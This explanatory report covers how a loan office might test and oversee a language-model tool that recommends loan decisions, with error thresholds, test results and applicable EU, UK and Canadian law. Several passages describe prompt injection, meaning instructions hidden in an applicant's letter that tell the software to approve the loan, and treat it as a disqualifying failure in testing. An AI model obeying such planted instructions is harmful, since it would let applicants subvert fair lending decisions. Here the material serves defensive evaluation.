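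The ratio also determines how to handle doubtful files. If an applicant has probability *q* of being eligible, the average penalty is 3*q* points for refusing and 1 − *q* for approving. Refusing is better only when *q* is below 25%. Prompting the tool to refuse all doubtful files would therefore contradict the managers' view of how serious each error is.

Limits also have to allow for chance. If the limit is a 5% error rate and the tool is wrong on 12 of 300 files, its measured rate is 4%, but its true rate could still be above 6%. The office should decide before the test whether the measured rate or the top of its confidence interval has to meet the limit. Using the top of the interval is safer, but a tool with a 4% error rate would then need a test of about 1,500 files to pass.

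### Failures that no average can offset

Some errors are too serious to average with the rest. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out that errors of the same type can differ greatly in severity depending on context. Their example is a patient who once took bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. The high oxygen levels used in general anaesthesia can cause severe and often fatal lung damage in such patients, even years later. An AI summary that omits an old prescription usually does little harm, but omitting this one could kill the patient, and an average would count both omissions equally.

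The loan office decides that any of these failures would disqualify its tool:

- It responds to the applicant's name or birthplace.
- It ignores one of the four conditions for a loan.
- It refuses nearly everyone in some group of eligible applicants.
- It obeys instructions hidden in an applicant's documents, such as a line in a letter telling the software to approve the loan.

The last of these is called prompt injection. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends testing for it separately because ordinary product tests won't reveal it. Each failure also needs a testable definition. For example, getting the same recommendation on both sides of the district boundary in most pairs would show that the tool ignores the residence rule, but one misread address would not.

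### Comparing the tool with the present process

For other errors, a tool doesn't need to be perfect, because the people who now make the decisions aren't perfect either. The Los Angeles court missed all six seriously defective requests in the researchers' random sample, so a tool that caught three of them would have been an improvement, provided it didn't raise too many false alarms.

To judge a tool fairly, an organisation should compare it with the realistic alternatives. If a checklist would prevent most of the loan officers' mistakes, for example, the office should compare the tool with officers who use one.

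Clegg and colleagues argue that comparing a language model's output with human performance isn't enough, because the model can make mistakes that people don't. An office's existing checks may miss these mistakes. A supervisor who knows to look for skipped pages and bad arithmetic may not think to check whether a payslip quoted in the summary exists.

A tool's errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. If an officer wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant may apply again and get a different officer. But a tool that misreads the applicant's type of payslip will probably misread it again. The office should therefore check whom the errors affect as well as how many there are.

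### The loan office's decision

In earlier tests, the tool often missed the income limit and seemed to favour one group's names, so the office repaired it. The tool now copies the facts from each file onto a standard form that omits names and birthplaces. Ordinary software compares the income with the limit, and the language model assesses the rest. The office repeated every test, except the lending experiment, on new files.

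| Test | Result | Limit set beforehand | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review, applicants with payslips | 30 of 600 wrong (5%, range 3.2% to 6.8%) | Top of range below 8% | Passes |
| Blind review, self-employed applicants | 19 of 100 wrong (19%, range 11% to 27%) | Top of range below 8% | No recommendations for this group |
| Repayment by people whom only the tool would approve | 7 of 50 loans unpaid (14%, range 7% to 26%) | Top of range below 28% | Passes, but for the old version, so track repayments |
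| Two wordings, easy files | 4 of 400 recommendations changed (1%) | Top of range below 3% | Passes |
| Two wordings, close calls | 30 of 100 recommendations changed | Top of range below 10% | Withhold the recommendation when wordings disagree |
| Pairs on either side of a rule's threshold | 3 of 400 pairs got the same recommendation | Top of range below 3% | Passes |
| Name or birthplace changed | 11 of 400 recommendations changed, against 12 on a plain rerun | Disqualified if clearly more than on a rerun | Passes |
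| Instructions hidden in a letter | Obeyed in 0 of 100 files | Disqualified if obeyed once | Passes, though the true rate could be up to 3% |
| Officers with the tool, against officers alone | 130 harm points per 1,000 files, against 180 (margin of error for the difference: 52) | At most 10 points worse | Passes, but the improvement isn't certain |

The office set the error limit for blind review at 8% because its officers are wrong on about 10% of files, and advice from a tool less accurate than they are could make their decisions worse. Self-employed people make up only 3% of applicants, so the tool's error rate across the whole caseload is about 5.4%, which would have met the limit.

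These results support a limited approval. For six months, officers will see recommendations only for applicants with payslips. The office will remove self-employed applicants' files before the tool runs and tell officers why those files have no recommendation, so that nobody mistakes the missing recommendation for a hint. When the two wordings disagree, the screen will display an instruction to assess the file in full. Clegg and colleagues similarly propose sending a critical judgment to a person when automated evaluators disagree.

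The approval expires after six months unless the managers renew it. It also names the person who can switch the tool off and lists the findings that require them to do so, such as one confirmed case in which the tool followed an applicant's hidden instructions.

### From silent running to wider use

Before officers see any recommendations, the tool should run silently on new files as they arrive, with its output hidden from anyone who decides them. This keeps the officers' decisions independent of the tool. New files can also reveal problems that were not visible in the archive, because they contain no notes added after a decision and may include blurred phone photographs where the archive has clean scans. Blind reviewers then decide a sample of the files, including some on which the tool and the officers agree.

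Silent running can give the office evidence of a mistake in time to correct it. If the tool would have approved someone an officer refused, a second officer should promptly review the file. The office should exclude these reviews from its accuracy figures, because rechecking only disagreements makes the figures misleading.

Silent running can't show how officers respond to the recommendations. To find out, the office can start with a limited release, using a lottery to select half of the eligible files to include a recommendation. If officers make fewer serious errors on those files than on the others, the office can raise the share. Extending the tool to self-employed applicants would need a new blind review and another period of silent running, because good results on payslips are only weak evidence that the tool would work well on business accounts.

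### Keeping some cases free of the tool

Even once the tool is in wider use, officers should decide a random share of files without its recommendation. Otherwise the office will soon have no current evidence of how well they decide alone, or whether they are losing the skill. These files also provide new test material, whereas assisted decisions may repeat the tool's errors. The office should select the files by lottery as they arrive, because officers given the choice would probably want help with the hard ones.

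The number of files depends on how small a fall in accuracy the office wants to detect. For a comparison between unassisted and assisted decisions, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose officers are right on 90% of files alone, and the office wants to know if they drop to 85% with the tool:

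n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

If the office handles 7,000 files a year, it needs to decide 680 of them, about one in ten, without the tool. Blind reviewers also have to decide those 680 files and 680 of the assisted ones. With two reviewers per file, a third when they disagree, and 20 minutes per decision, the review takes nearly 1,000 hours. If the tool saves officers five minutes on each of the other 6,320 files, or about 530 hours a year, the review takes almost twice as much time as the tool saves.

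The office could accept a less sensitive check. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200 files in each group and 290 hours of review, but a drop of five points would probably go unnoticed. The office could also spread the larger sample over two or three years, but it would then learn of any harm later. For a small organisation, the case for a tool may therefore depend on better decisions rather than saved time.

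Handling files without the tool can also harm applicants. If the tool cuts errors from 10% to 7%, the 680 files handled without it will have about 20 more errors than they would have had with it. Blind reviewers check all of those files, so the office can correct the mistakes they find, as long as the reviews happen quickly.

The sample has to include both approvals and refusals. Suppose the tool recommends 800 approvals, of which 2% are wrong, and 200 refusals, of which 20% are wrong. It is wrong on 56 of 1,000 files, or 5.6%, but checking only the approvals would give an error rate of 2%. Canada's immigration department could concentrate on approvals because its early tool never refused anyone.

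Complaints won't supply the missing evidence, since people who wrongly get a loan have no reason to complain and people who are wrongly refused may not know it. If the sample contains too few refusals, the office can run the tool silently on new files and select more of the files the tool would refuse, weighting them as in the blind review.

### When to test again

A tool can change without anyone at the office editing it. Zhou notes that suppliers release new model versions and that the documents a tool searches change over time. Either can alter the tool's behaviour with no visible change to the host software. Other changes affect the cases or the officers.

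| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every test of the tool alone, then silent running; the trial with officers if its errors or explanations look different |
| Edited prompt or standard form | Blind-reviewed files not used for editing, wording, altered cases, hidden instructions |
| Changed rule, such as a higher income limit | Blind decisions under the new rule, and pairs around the new threshold |
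| Different caseload, such as many more self-employed applicants | Blind review of the new type of file, and outcomes when they become known |
| Different past cases or documents for the tool to search | Blind-reviewed files, and runs with the retrieved decisions removed and reversed |
| New screen, training or instructions for officers | The trial with officers |

Many of these repeats take little work because the office already has the correct answers. It can run the old and new versions on the same blind-reviewed files and examine every recommendation that changed, even if the average stayed the same. Files from the unassisted sample can replace any that staff have used to edit the prompt.

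### What the law requires

The laws discussed here don't rule out agreement with past decisions as evidence but, judging by their requirements, it would not be sufficient on its own under any of them.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those for credit assessment, employment and education, according to the National Law Review. As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as these and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

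The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but sets no minimum figure. The instructions for use must state the level and the measures used to assess it. Systems that continue to learn in use must also have safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased output influences later input. *Article 9* requires developers to test a system before its release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

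A developer could include the agreement rate among those measures. But the loan tool is meant to help officers apply the rules correctly, and a threshold for agreement alone can't show that it does. Agreement also can't show whether the people overseeing the system are able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output, as the European Commission's *Article 14* requires.

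Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the provision on automation bias as requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors lowered the scores of even physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. They must also keep its logs for at least six months. A lender that deletes the logs after six months won't have them when a twelve-month loan comes due, so it should keep them longer if data protection law allows.

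In the UK, Article 22C of the data protection regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires organisations to inform people about significant decisions that use personal data and have no meaningful human involvement. Organisations must also let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought these safeguards into force on 5 February 2026. The safeguards include no accuracy standard, so an organisation has the same duties even if its tool matches every past decision.

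Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. For an office whose staff make the final decision, whether the safeguards apply therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful". Under draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a trained person with authority to change the result should consider the relevant facts in every case (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). Occasional spot checks aren't sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

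A decision-support tool could legally become an automated decision system if an officer accepts its recommendations without reading the files. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found this problem in recruitment, where many employers described their tools as decision support although often no human was meaningfully involved. A very high agreement rate in live use may give a regulator reason to ask whether officers are deciding at all.

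The details could still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO has also been gathering evidence for a statutory code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which also covers tools that only assist an officer, requires federal departments to test for unintended bias before launch. Measuring agreement with past decisions can't meet that requirement, because a tool that copies the officers' bias will agree with them more often.
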